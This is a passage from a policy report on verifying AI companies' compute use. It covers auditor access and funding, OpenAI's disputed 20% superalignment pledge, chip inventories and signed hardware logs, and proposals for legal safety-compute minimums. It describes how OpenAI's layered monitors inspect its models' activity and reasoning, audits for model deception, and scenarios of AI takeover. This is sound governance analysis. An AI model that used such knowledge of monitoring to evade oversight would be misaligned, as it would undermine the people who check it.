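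| AAL-3 | Several years | Full access to all models, and authority to examine anything | Several million dollars a year | Someone other than the company must pay |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Verification down to the hardware | Several million dollars a year | Government probably has to take part |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced developers. Some of them work for organisations that evaluate models, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in a larger market for audits. Their cost estimates nevertheless look low next to the OpenAI investigation. The credits alone were worth about as much as an entire AAL-1 audit, although the investigators were on site for only six days. Brundage and colleagues did expect that rising stakes might justify spending more on compute, which could cancel out savings from automation.

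They also argue that auditors need sufficient compute and an API with permissive rate limits. To be enforceable, a rule would have to define "sufficient." It could have the auditor estimate the queries and tokens that the agreed questions require, and oblige the developer to supply them fast enough to finish on time. This would work better than a fixed sum of money, because token prices change and an investigation of 1,300 long transcripts needs far more compute than a test with short answers. The EU's rules for official evaluations already let the Commission set requirements for speed and throughput. Developers could owe the same duty to private auditors, with a regulator to settle disputes.

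A cap on auditors' compute would address a possible objection from developers, that auditors who don't pay for compute have no reason to economise. The cap could be generous. The 200,000 GPU-hours that $400,000 would rent are about seven minutes' use of OpenAI's fleet, by Epoch AI's median estimate for the end of 2025. The cost would be more serious for a small developer, so the cap should depend on revenue or total compute.

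Access to the model needs its own clause, tied to the purpose of the audit. For a fairness audit, a large number of queries may be enough. For a deception audit, the work of Goyal and colleagues suggests that auditors should ask for access to at least one hidden layer, and to more if they must rule out swapped answers. After a serious incident, the developer should have to preserve the model involved and let investigators run it in a secure environment. Otherwise, a company could provide unlimited credits for its other models and still prevent the most important tests.

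The rule must also specify who pays. Brundage and colleagues require outside payment only at AAL-3 and above, and they consider AAL-3 very difficult to achieve today. Outside funding could cover compute much sooner than salaries, because compute is easy to measure and the sums are fairly small. A regulator could buy the credits and pass them on to the auditor, perhaps with money from a charge on developers such as the surcharge proposed in California. The developer would still provide the service, but no longer as a gift to the auditor. Until then, auditors should report free credits as METR did, with an estimate of their value, and companies should have no right to withdraw them before the auditor publishes.

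Independent funding would do little good if auditors still had to rely on the company's own model to read all the evidence. They should have the right to use a second model of their choice, on public machines or on auditor-controlled hardware inside the company. Certification schemes like California's SB 813 could make this a condition for the most serious investigations, since a small auditor is unlikely to own the necessary chips.

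One objection is that all of this comes too early. Cotra (2026), who took part in the OpenAI investigation, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the science of loss-of-control risk is still "nascent" and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Cotra worries that it is too soon to talk of "verifying" and "auditing". This is a strong argument against a law that lists approved tests or equates a certain number of GPU-hours with safety, but a weaker one against a duty to supply resources, because researchers need models, data and compute to develop better methods.

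Others want regular assessments to begin now. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, recommends continuous assessments inside companies, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. If each quarterly report used as many credits as the OpenAI investigation, the credits alone would cost $1.6 million a year for each company. Routine assessments may need far fewer credits than an emergency investigation, but no assessor can plan a year of work around donated credits. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators get too little access or too few resources.

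A legal duty to admit investigators and give them what they need would also ease the pressure that METR described. The investigators had to consider whether a harsh report would make companies less willing to invite anyone in after the next incident. Under such a duty, a company couldn't respond to criticism by keeping the next team out.

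## OpenAI's 20 percent pledge and how to check one

METR and Redwood were investigating one incident, so OpenAI could hand over a limited set of files. A claim about how a company divides its compute is harder to check because it covers every chip the company uses for months or years. OpenAI made such a claim in July 2023, when it promised 20% of its compute to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. People familiar with the research team's work later told journalists that the team had received a small fraction of that. OpenAI maintained that it was keeping the promise, and outsiders still can't determine which account is right.

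### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team led by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist at the time, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment. Alignment is the work of making AI behave as people intend, and "superalignment" was OpenAI's term for doing this with systems that people can no longer supervise reliably. OpenAI gave itself four years to solve the problem and said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the effort over that time.

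OpenAI wanted to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then run that system on vast amounts of compute to scale up the research. It also planned to train misaligned models on purpose to test whether its methods would detect them.

OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both leaders resigned. In a Fortune article that month, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) reported that six people familiar with the team's work said it had never received the compute. The team got far less than 20% in the company's quarterly budgets, and managers routinely turned down its requests for "flex" compute, or extra GPU time between budgets. The team published some research, but one source told Kahn that the lack of compute had held back its more ambitious ideas. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI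 did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

Four people who had worked on the team or closely with it put its real share of OpenAI's compute at between 1% and 2%, according to Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's April 2026 New Yorker article *Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?* (quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*). A researcher on the team added that most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. The researchers believed that OpenAI was keeping better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. When Leike complained to Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, she replied that the commitment had never been realistic.

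### OpenAI's answer

In July 2024, in a letter published by Senator Schatz's office (2024), five US senators asked OpenAI whether it planned to honour its commitment to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to safety research. They asked for the actual percentage only if the answer was no. OpenAI answered yes, so it did not have to give a number to answer the question.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) reported that OpenAI would continue to uphold the promise "over multiple years". The company added in its letter that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company rather than in a single team. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote the same in a post that NDTV (2024) reproduced. He promised at least 20% of "the computing resources", without the words that limited the pledge to what OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

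OpenAI has a point about the team, because it said in the 2023 announcement that it expected many teams to contribute. Compute that other teams used for superalignment would therefore count, and Kahn's sources and the New Yorker's may not have known how much that was. But OpenAI had called the new team its "chief basic research bet". If that team got 1% or 2%, other teams would have had to use most of the promised compute on the same problem for OpenAI to keep its pledge, and no public figures show that they did.

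OpenAI's case is weaker when it applies the pledge to safety in general. In 2023 it said the superalignment work would add to its existing efforts to make products such as ChatGPT safer. Under the 2024 description, those efforts also count, so OpenAI could meet part of the pledge with work it would have done anyway.

### How little 20 percent of an old stock can be

The words "secured to date" limit the promise to the compute that OpenAI had in July 2023, but don't specify how much of it the research would get in any one year. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether the promise meant 20% each year for four years, 5% each year, or 1–2% at first and most of it in the fourth year.

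The difference is large because OpenAI's compute grew so fast. The company says its capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025, roughly tripling each year. The table assumes that this growth continues and counts the compute of July 2023 as 1.

| Year of the pledge | Total compute | 20% of the 2023 stock each year, as a share of the total | 5% of the 2023 stock each year, as a share of the total |
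|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 3 | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| 3 | 9 | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 27 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

If the company's compute in the first year is one unit, it uses 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 units over the four years. Twenty percent of all that compute would be 8 units, 20% of the old stock each year would be 0.8 units, and 5% of the old stock each year would be 0.2 units. The most generous reading of the pledge therefore gives 40 times as much compute as the least generous one. Many people had the most generous reading in mind, including the senators and Tech Brew. In 2026, Tech Brew described the promise as a fifth of OpenAI's computing power.

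What The New Yorker's figure implies also depends on when OpenAI's compute is measured. If that compute tripled every year, it would have grown about 2.5-fold in the ten months that the team existed. If the four sources meant 1% to 2% of OpenAI's compute at the end of that period, the team was using 2.5% to 5% of the July 2023 stock. That is far below 20%, but the top of the range would just satisfy a promise of 5% a year. The pledge's four years run until July 2027, so OpenAI could still argue that most of the compute is yet to come. If it used 1% or 2% of the July 2023 stock in each of the first three years, the remaining 14% to 17% would be about 0.5% or 0.6% of its total compute in the fourth.

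The testimony still makes it very likely that OpenAI broke the promise as its own researchers understood it. To check whether OpenAI broke the promise as written, someone would need the size of its July 2023 compute stock, a record of what each project used, and an agreed list of what counts as superalignment. OpenAI has published none of these. A pledge of a fixed number of H100-equivalent hours a year, for named kinds of research, would have been much easier to check.

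### The cost of monitoring

In August 2026 OpenAI published another 20% figure, unrelated to the pledge. After the attack on Hugging Face, it expanded the automated monitoring of its own models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how this works. Small detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and written reasoning. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can rule out a real problem within 30 minutes.

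OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses compute equal to "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored". The requirement covers reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and evaluations, if the model uses tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, a more capable model that OpenAI had not yet released, it covers every use with tools. It does not cover other work, including ordinary pre-training.

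Some reports misstated the 20 percent figure as a share of all of OpenAI's compute. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* first gives the figure correctly but then describes dedicating "a fifth of an advanced computing cluster" to monitoring. Suppose a company uses 100 units of compute, 30 of them for inference that it monitors. At 20 percent, the monitoring adds 6 units, or 6 ÷ 106 ≈ 6% of the new total. Even if the company monitored all 100 units, the share would be 20 ÷ 120, or one-sixth. OpenAI's real share is unknown because, as The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out, the company did not disclose how much of its compute it monitors.

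Monitoring reduces risk, so a broad definition of safety compute would include it. Under the table's assumptions, 20% of the 2023 stock is 0.7% of OpenAI's compute in the fourth year. Monitoring alone would use that much if the inference it covered took up about 4% of OpenAI's total compute. OpenAI might therefore meet that year's pledge, as the company now describes it, without doing any of the research it announced in 2023.

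To check a promise like this, a regulator would need to know how much compute the developer has, how much of it goes to training and to inference, and whether the work the developer counts as safety work is really safety work. A government that supplies public compute must also check whether its users do what they proposed.

### How much compute a developer has

The most direct method is a chip inventory, which lists each chip's type, serial number, location and owner. Inspectors can then visit data centres and look for a random sample. If 1% of the listed chips were missing, the chance that 300 random checks would find every chip in place is

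0.99^300 ≈ 0.05,

so the inspectors would notice a problem about 95% of the time.

Such visits can confirm that the listed chips exist but not that the list is complete. A regulator needs records from someone else to check that, such as chip makers' sales records or electricity meter readings. If an H100 draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, a site using 100 megawatts can run about 71,000 of them. Newer chips do more work per kilowatt, so electricity use gives only a rough estimate of total computing power unless the regulator also knows which chips the site has.

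Cloud records work better for developers that rent chips, as OpenAI and Anthropic mostly do. The cloud provider bills for chip time, so it has its own reasons to keep accurate records, which the regulator can compare with the developer's. Google trains its models in its own data centres, so a regulator has no outside provider's bills to use. Two companies in a joint venture or sublease can both report the same chips, so a rule has to specify which company counts them.

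The regulator also has to convert different chips into one unit. By the speeds used in earlier calculations, an A100 does about 31% of the work of an H100. Suppose a safety team gets 20% of a company's GPU-hours, all on A100s, while everyone else uses H100s. Its share of the computing is then

20 × 0.31 ÷ (20 × 0.31 + 80) ≈ 7%.

This is why it matters whether the superalignment team really had the oldest chips. A count of GPU-hours would have missed the difference.

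Checking a percentage pledge requires a fairly exact figure for the company's total compute. Even if an auditor knew that Google DeepMind used 100,000 H100-equivalents for safety, Epoch AI's range for the company's total would put the share anywhere from 4% to 10%.

### Training and inference

Safety work takes up a larger share of a company's research compute than of its total compute. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that companies report how they allocate compute, and gave a snapshot of Anthropic's own allocation. Safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's compute for AI research and development in the week of July 13–20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). If research and development used half of Anthropic's total compute, as it did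 at OpenAI in 2025, safety work would be about 3% of the total. A single week may also be unusual, since starting a large training run can lower the safety share even if the safety work doesn't change.

Workload classification is the main way to separate the uses of compute. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, propose that each company keep a database of every job on its chips so that it can prove it has slowed its capability research. Each entry would record the GPU-hours, chip type, time and user. Entries for research jobs would also point to the code and data, and entries for inference would name the model and count the tokens. The company would sort the jobs by use, estimate how much compute stood idle, and publish each category's share, perhaps every two weeks. A third-party auditor would then verify the shares.

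Much of this should be feasible, because large companies already have to divide their chips among teams. According to Kahn, OpenAI reassessed its compute budget every quarter, so it must have had some record of what the superalignment team received. Auditors should compare the compute that managers granted in the budget with the compute that people used, as recorded in the logs.

Training and inference have become harder to separate, though. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a grader scores them, and the training program adjusts the model accordingly. Producing the answers is inference, but its purpose is training. Companies may also train new models on the answers they give to customers. Dean and Larsen therefore record whether inference feeds into training and separate customers' use from the company's own. These distinctions are more useful for a safety pledge than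 a simple split between training and inference.

Auditors who don't trust a company's logs could ask for signed hardware records. Some data-centre chips, including the H100, can already sign a statement about the firmware they run, using a secret key inside the chip. Anyone can check the signature, which becomes invalid if someone alters the statement. A chip with suitable firmware could sign a record of the hours it was in use in the same way.

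Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, proposed a more ambitious version in 2023. From time to time, each chip would store a signed fingerprint of the model's parameters. The developer would keep the data, the code and intermediate copies of the model. An inspector would pick a short stretch of the training, rerun it on a trusted computer and compare the result with the next fingerprint. If the developer divided a run of 10^26 FLOP into 10,000 stretches and the inspector reran ten, the check would take

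10^26 × 10 ÷ 10,000 = 10^23 FLOP,

or about 69,000 GPU-hours. That costs roughly $140,000 at $2 per hour, a thousandth of the cost of the original run.

No regulator routinely uses such a system. Large runs don't repeat exactly, because chips may add numbers in a different order, so any comparison between runs has to allow for small differences. The developer would also have to put its data and code on a computer that both sides trust. A signed record can prove what a chip computed, but people would still have to judge why the computation was done.

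### The reporting rule of 2023 and what remains

The United States briefly had a rule that covered part of this. President Biden's October 2023 executive order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry. Companies had to tell the Commerce Department about any planned or ongoing training run using more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. They also had to report how they protected the model against theft and what their safety tests had found.

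The order also required anyone who owned or built a very large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power. The threshold was a theoretical speed of 10^20 operations per second at a single data centre. At 10^15 operations per second each, 100,000 H100 chips would reach that threshold and could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about a month. The Commerce Department ran a pilot survey in 2024 and that September proposed making the reports quarterly. It never finished the rule, and President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

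The 2023 rule would not have settled the dispute over OpenAI's pledge. It counted each cluster separately, so it did not produce a total for each company, and it did not require companies to report how they divided their compute between safety and other work. It would, however, have given the government regular information about the largest clusters and training runs to compare with the companies' own statements.

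No federal law has replaced it. The testing framework in the June 2026 executive order is voluntary, and the Great American AI Act was still a discussion draft in July. In the EU, providers of general-purpose models must document the compute and time used to train each model, and the AI Office can request these records. The records help check the size of individual training runs, but not the compute used for experiments that never become products or the share of compute used for safety.

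California's SB 53 does not require companies to report their compute either, but it forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they follow their own published safety frameworks. A company that wrote a compute pledge into its framework would risk a penalty of up to $1 million if it misreported the result. Dean and Larsen recommend starting with the safety framework and moving later to a channel with stronger liability, such as financial reports. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so a pledge as vague as OpenAI's from 2023 would be hard to enforce, because a company could honestly believe the interpretation that suited it.

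### Whether safety work is safety

Companies and their critics can agree on how many GPU-hours were used and still disagree about what they were for. *Introducing Superalignment* proposes an AI system that does alignment research about as well as a person. Such a system would be a major advance in capability, even if its makers wanted it only for alignment. In August 2026 OpenAI listed among its alignment techniques better reward models, which score a model's behaviour during training, and training that stops models from exploiting flaws in their graders. Both techniques can make a model a better product as well as a safer one.

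Dean and Larsen count work as capability research if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even when it also improves safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, similarly would rather label harmless work as capability research than let real capability research pass as something else, though they don't much mind how a company labels work that needs little compute. They acknowledge that the boundary is too fuzzy for any definition to show whether a project will make models more capable.

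This strictness makes sense for people who want to slow capability research. It fits a safety pledge less well, because much genuine alignment research would get no credit, and a company might drop that research to meet its target. A better report would separate three categories: work meant only for safety, work that serves both safety and capabilities, and everything else. The public could then see whether a claimed 20% was, for example, 5% safety-only work and 15% work that serves both purposes. Counting only published research would avoid some of these judgments but would leave out useful work that is too dangerous to publish.

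Auditors can test a company's labels by sampling. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies describe, for example, 30 randomly chosen projects from outside capability research, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. Suppose mislabelled projects use 10% of the compute in this category. The chance that none of them appears in 30 independent draws is 0.9^30, or about 4%. If they use only 2%, the chance rises to 0.98^30, or 55%. Sampling is likely to catch large errors but can easily miss small ones. It also works only if the reader can recognise a wrong label from the project's description. Having two reviewers judge the same projects separately would at least show how often experts disagree.

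Dean and Larsen consider their basic method too weak to verify a slowdown when companies have strong reasons to misreport. With additional measures, they estimate that auditors could keep the error to about 6%. That would be accurate enough to confirm a large cut in capability research, which takes up 64% of compute in their illustrative example, but all other research takes up only 4%. If the 6% refers to total compute, the possible error is larger than the entire share a safety pledge would cover. The estimate may also change, since Larsen and Dean (2026) wrote in the post announcing the proposal that they were "not very confident in any given detail".

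Resident auditors could reduce the error, because they can ask engineers what a job was for and see how the company applied its labels. Being present all year, they can also notice when a company changes its definitions. Anthropic plans to have evaluators from several outside organisations verify its measurements, including those on compute, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. But resident auditors depend on the company's goodwill, and the company may redact their evidence, as METR's work has already shown. Redaction may matter less here, because totals and percentages should be easier to publish than details of research methods.

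### Whether users of public compute do as they proposed

Governments have an advantage in checking the users of public compute, because the operator of a public cluster runs the machines and its logs record who started each job, how many chips the job used and for how long. An officer can compare these records with the user's proposal. In one of NAIRR's model applications, a team asked for 50,000 GPU-hours for about 200 training runs, an average of 250 GPU-hours each. If the logs showed a single job of 40,000 GPU-hours, the officer would have good reason to ask the team about it.

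Users may have innocent reasons for departing from their research plans, and a team that finds an unexpected weakness in a model should be free to investigate it. A sensible rule would let users change direction if they told the operator, and would pause an award only if they failed to explain a large departure. Operators could also release large awards in stages, giving a team the second half after a short report on the first. Britain already asks applicants to name their users and sets usage quotas, which makes it easier to tell who is responsible for a job.

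However, logs show little about what the compute was used for. Retraining an open model to refuse dangerous requests and retraining it to answer them can use the same chips for the same number of hours. Someone has to look at the data or the results to tell them apart. NAIRR's duty to publish helps, since anyone can compare the paper with the proposal. But Hao and colleagues found that papers often leave out experiments and some of the GPUs used.

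The government has a harder time checking vouchers and API credits, because the records belong to a private provider. A bill shows how much a university spent but not what it tested. The company could look at the requests, but then it would learn how an evaluator was probing its model. A funder should ask the company only for totals and get any further explanation from the researchers.

How much checking makes sense depends on the size of the award and the subject of the project. An award of 50,000 GPU-hours is worth about $100,000 at $2 per hour, and a full review by an expert could cost several thousand dollars. A reasonable approach would be to review every project in a sensitive field and a random sample of the rest.

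### Protecting people who speak up

Almost everything the public knows about the superalignment team's compute comes from people who spoke to journalists. Kahn's sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs, their vested shares, or both. At the time, OpenAI had departing employees sign agreements that let it take back those shares if they criticised the company. Altman wrote that OpenAI had never used this clause and that he was embarrassed by it. In its reply to the senators, OpenAI pledged not to enforce such agreements, except where both sides had promised not to criticise each other.

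In California, SB 53 now protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the state's Attorney General or a federal authority about a violation of the law, or about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also have an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

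A researcher who received 2% of the compute instead of the promised 20% might not qualify for whistleblower protection under SB 53. A shortage of chips for long-term research is unlikely to count as a specific and substantial danger, and breaking a voluntary promise does not by itself violate the law. The researcher's legal position would be clearer if the pledge were part of the company's safety framework, because a false statement about it would then be illegal. Legislators could also protect any employee who reports in good faith that a company has published false compute figures.

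Whistleblowers can expose a false record more easily than they can make up for the lack of a record. Kahn's sources agreed that the team had received much less than 20%, but they disagreed about when the trouble began. Most said it grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman and then lost influence, while one said it had existed from the start. Employees usually know what their own team received, but few know the company's total.

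### Secrecy, privacy and cost

Companies can reasonably object that compute figures reveal their plans. Competitors could infer from a sudden rise in the share used for training that a new model is coming, especially if reports appear every two weeks. The objection is weaker for the yearly share used for safety. Anthropic published such a share voluntarily, and OpenAI has disclosed its total capacity. A regulator could receive exact figures in confidence and publish rounded percentages a few months later. The public would then have to trust the regulator, but that is better than trusting the company alone.

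The privacy problem comes mainly from inference. Dean and Larsen's database would include transcripts of customers' conversations, except where a customer's contract forbids the company to keep them. An auditor can measure shares of compute from chip time and token counts, without reading the transcripts. Transcripts matter when the auditor is judging what the company's own staff used a model for. The auditor could therefore see only staff transcripts, with codes in place of employees' names.

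The cost would be small for the largest developers. Suppose an audit team of 20 people costs $6 million a year. Anthropic's 1.19 million H100-equivalents, at $2 per hour, would cost

1,190,000 × 8,760 × $2 ≈ $21 billion

a year to rent, so the audit would add about 0.03%. New logging software and the time of the company's engineers would come on top, but even ten times the cost would be under a third of one percent. For a developer with a hundredth of that compute, the same team would cost nearly 3% of the compute bill. Such a company could file a simple yearly statement with its cloud invoices attached, and face a full audit only if the two disagreed.

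## Proposals for a legal minimum of safety compute

OpenAI could reinterpret its 20% pledge because it was voluntary and vague. A safety compute minimum would put such a share into law. An early version of the idea concerned money rather than chips. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023, published in *Science* in 2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. This work would include testing whether a model would use its dangerous abilities, and developing defences against cyberattacks, biological threats and influence campaigns.

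A third of a research budget differs from a third of a company's compute, since budgets also pay salaries and much of the compute serves customers. If a company uses half of its compute for research, as OpenAI did in 2025, a third of its research compute is about 17% of its total compute. Anthropic's estimate of about 6% of research compute is less than a fifth of what the one-third standard would require if it applied to compute.

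More detailed proposals followed the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed on July 21, 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later suggested that the industry might have to slow down to give society time to adapt, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not specify what those tools should be. Senior executives were among the signatories, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), and OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee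 Open Letter*.

### The AI Futures Project's plan

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind Dean and Larsen's reporting scheme, answered the following week with *How to pace the US frontier*, which sets out four options that the group calls tentative. The government would start with the simplest and move to harder ones as it gained experience, choosing either the compute minimums or the limit on newer models.

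| Option | What a company would have to do | A difficulty with it |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Use all its compute to serve outside customers | It leaves no compute for safety research |
| Compute minimums | Use at least 70% for outside customers and 25% for published safety research or gifts | It slows progress most at the stage when delay is least valuable |
| Limit on newer models | Use only models that finished training at least nine months ago to help with AI research | Auditors have to recognise AI research when they see it |
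| Risk ceiling | Keep its estimated risk of catastrophe below a monthly limit | It depends on the judgement of the people who estimate the risk |

Under the compute minimums, the 70% share lets companies keep earning revenue while it takes chips away from research. A company could get around the limit on research by selling computing to a friendly outside firm that generates training data and sends it back, or by training new models on its records of customers' conversations. To prevent this, the AI Futures Project would have companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on customers' data. Auditors with extensive access inside each company would check that the compute reported as serving customers was used for that purpose.

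The 25% share would go to safety research that the company publishes, or to nonprofit organisations that work on AI safety. That leaves 5% for capability research, including training, experiments and AI agents that do research. The government would measure how fast models improved and adjust the percentages. For a company that starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety and 45% with customers, the plan would cut capability research by nine-tenths, multiply safety compute by five and give customers more.

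The AI Futures Project wants to begin with a safety minimum of only about 5% of a company's compute, which would do little harm even if companies spent all of it on capabilities. At OpenAI, that would still be about 87,000 H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's median estimate for the end of 2025, or 16 times the number of chips in Britain's Isambard-AI. Few safety teams have run experiments on that scale, so a gradual start would also give them time to hire people and plan useful work.

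The group's members disagree about whether aggressive limits should start now, but agree that the limits should apply once AI can fully automate software engineering. In August, their median forecasts for this were between 2027 and 2030. They also agree that pilots should start immediately, and think a safety minimum of 5% to 20% is the pilot with the greatest direct benefits.

### Publication instead of a definition of safety

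The AI Futures Project proposes requiring companies to publish the research they do with their safety compute, which aims to avoid the problem of judging which projects count as safety research. A company that used this compute for capability research would pay the whole cost but share the benefit with its competitors. Auditors would mainly check that the company had published the work, which is easier than judging what the work was for.

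By default, a company would publish the results of every job that counted towards the minimum, along with the code. Regulators could approve exceptions in advance, such as for code that would reveal a model's design. Researchers could ask the auditors for further redactions, but the auditors would make sure that the company still published any progress on capabilities. Once the arrangement seemed to produce safety research without much progress on capabilities, the government would raise the minimum towards 25%.

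Publication would remove much of the reward for relabelling capability research as safety research, but not all of it. A company under a minimum has to use the compute anyway, so it compares published safety research with published capability research, and the capability research may still improve its products. A company with a large lead would hesitate to teach its competitors new methods, but one that was behind might not mind. Companies could also favour discoveries that depend on their own data or models and that competitors therefore could not exploit.

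Publication also doesn't guarantee that the research is good. A company could run large, uninformative experiments and publish every result. Because a minimum measures only the amount of compute used, a regulator would need outside experts to review the quality of the research, even if those experts never had to decide whether a project counted as safety research.

The main drawback of requiring companies to publish all their code is that the research could become less relevant. Companies would avoid using their latest algorithms in safety experiments, because competitors could copy them. Researchers might then study older or simplified systems whose failures differ from those of the newest models. Allowing more secrecy would make the research more relevant but harder to check. Companies would probably push hard for secrecy, as Anthropic's redactions of METR's evidence suggest.

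The AI Futures Project considers another approach competitive with publication. Companies could keep their safety research private while auditors confirmed that it was safety research and estimated how much it would improve the company's best models. The government would adjust the minimum if the improvement was large. This would suit work on secret algorithms better, but it would require the judgements that publication was meant to avoid.

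### Why its authors would prefer a limit on risk

The AI Futures Project treats compute shares as a proxy for what it cares about, the chance of a catastrophe. Its best guess at an ideal rule is a limit on risk. Several outside assessors would each estimate the risk from a company's operations over a coming period, and the government would require a weighted average of their estimates to stay below the limit.

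The example limit is about 1% per company per month. This comes from a scenario in which AI takes over irreversibly with a probability of 75% at full speed and about 40% under the ceiling. If three companies each ran a 1% risk every month, the chance of avoiding disaster for 17 months would be

0.99^(3 × 17) ≈ 0.60,

which matches the 40% risk. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that such a limit is enormously high compared with the standards for aircraft.

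A risk ceiling would reward a company for choosing a safer but less efficient design, or for withdrawing a model it caught misbehaving, but a fixed compute share would not. A fixed share also adds most of its extra time early, when models are less capable. The AI Futures Project thinks time near the end would be more valuable because more capable models could help with safety research.

Nobody has a reliable method for estimating a monthly risk of catastrophe, and companies would press assessors for low numbers. A hostile government could also use the estimates to punish a company it disliked, which would be harder if every company had to spend the same minimum percentage of its compute on safety. This minimum is a cruder rule, but a regulator could check it against records of chip use.

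### Gan's model of the trade-off

Neither the one-third proposal nor the 25% minimum comes with a calculation of who should give up the compute. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, supplies one. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, divides a company's compute into shares for capability research (x), safety research (s) and customers (i):

x + s + i = 1.

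The baseline starts at x = 0.50, s = 0.05 and i = 0.45. It covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at nearly all intellectual work. If nothing changes, this period lasts 18 months.

Capability research moves faster with more compute, but with diminishing returns. In the baseline, its pace at a given level of capability is proportional to the square root of the compute it uses. Compared with the starting share of 50%, the pace at a given capability and date is therefore

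√(x ÷ 0.50).

If a company cuts capability research from 50% to 5% of its compute, as the AI Futures Project's minimums would require, the research slows to about 32% of its previous pace (√(0.05 ÷ 0.50) ≈ 0.32), even though its compute falls by 90%.

The takeoff period would not become three times as long, because total compute keeps growing. Gan assumes that it doubles every six months, which makes research capacity double every twelve. The finishing date T, in months, then follows from

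2^(T/12) = 1 + (2^(18/12) − 1) ÷ 0.32 ≈ 6.8,

so T is about 33. The cut delays the end of the period by about 15 months. Without growth in compute, the period would last 57 months.

Safety research could shorten the delay by advancing capabilities. In its own modelling, the AI Futures Project assumes that research under the 25% minimum would help capabilities as much as another 5% of compute spent on them directly. With that assumption, capability research in Gan's formula has the equivalent of 10% of compute, its pace is 45% of the original, and the period ends after 28 months instead of 33.

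### Who should give up the compute

Extra safety compute can come from customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers does not delay new levels of capability, but it leaves customers with less compute in the meantime. Taking it from capability research preserves customers' share and delays each new level, which gives safety researchers more time before it arrives. The delay also means that society spends longer with each dangerous model and customers wait longer for better ones.

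Customers face another loss if the period ends later. Gan assumes that capability research stops when the period ends, which frees its chips for other uses. If customers can use all of these chips, their share rises from 45% to 95%, so they lose a lot with each month of delay. If the chips are unsuitable for serving customers, their share stays at 45% and they lose much less.

If customers can use more than 63.5% of all compute after the takeoff period, taking extra safety compute from them reduces more risk for each unit of service lost than taking it from capability research. Below that level, the reverse is true. Gan calculates this funding threshold for a company that has already raised its safety share from 5% to about 15% by taking compute from customers. The threshold is not a recommended share for customers during the takeoff period.

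The threshold depends heavily on other assumptions, as the table shows.

| Assumption | Funding threshold |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 63.5% |
| Capability research starts with 65% of compute | 97.4% |
| Capability research starts with 35% of compute | 46.6% |
| Research pace rises in direct proportion to compute | 41.1% |
| Customers may lose three times as much service | 106.5% |
| The value of services to customers levels off much faster | 239.9% |

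A threshold above 100% means that capability research is always the better source, since customers can't use more than all the compute. Gan finds that if capability research starts with more than 64% of compute, it should contribute regardless of how much customers could use later. Accounts that Anthropic filed for its share offering show that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. That figure includes free users and the company's internal use, so the research share could be below 64%. Still, it gives some support for taking safety compute from capability research, as the AI Futures Project's plan does.

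### What the risk figures rest on

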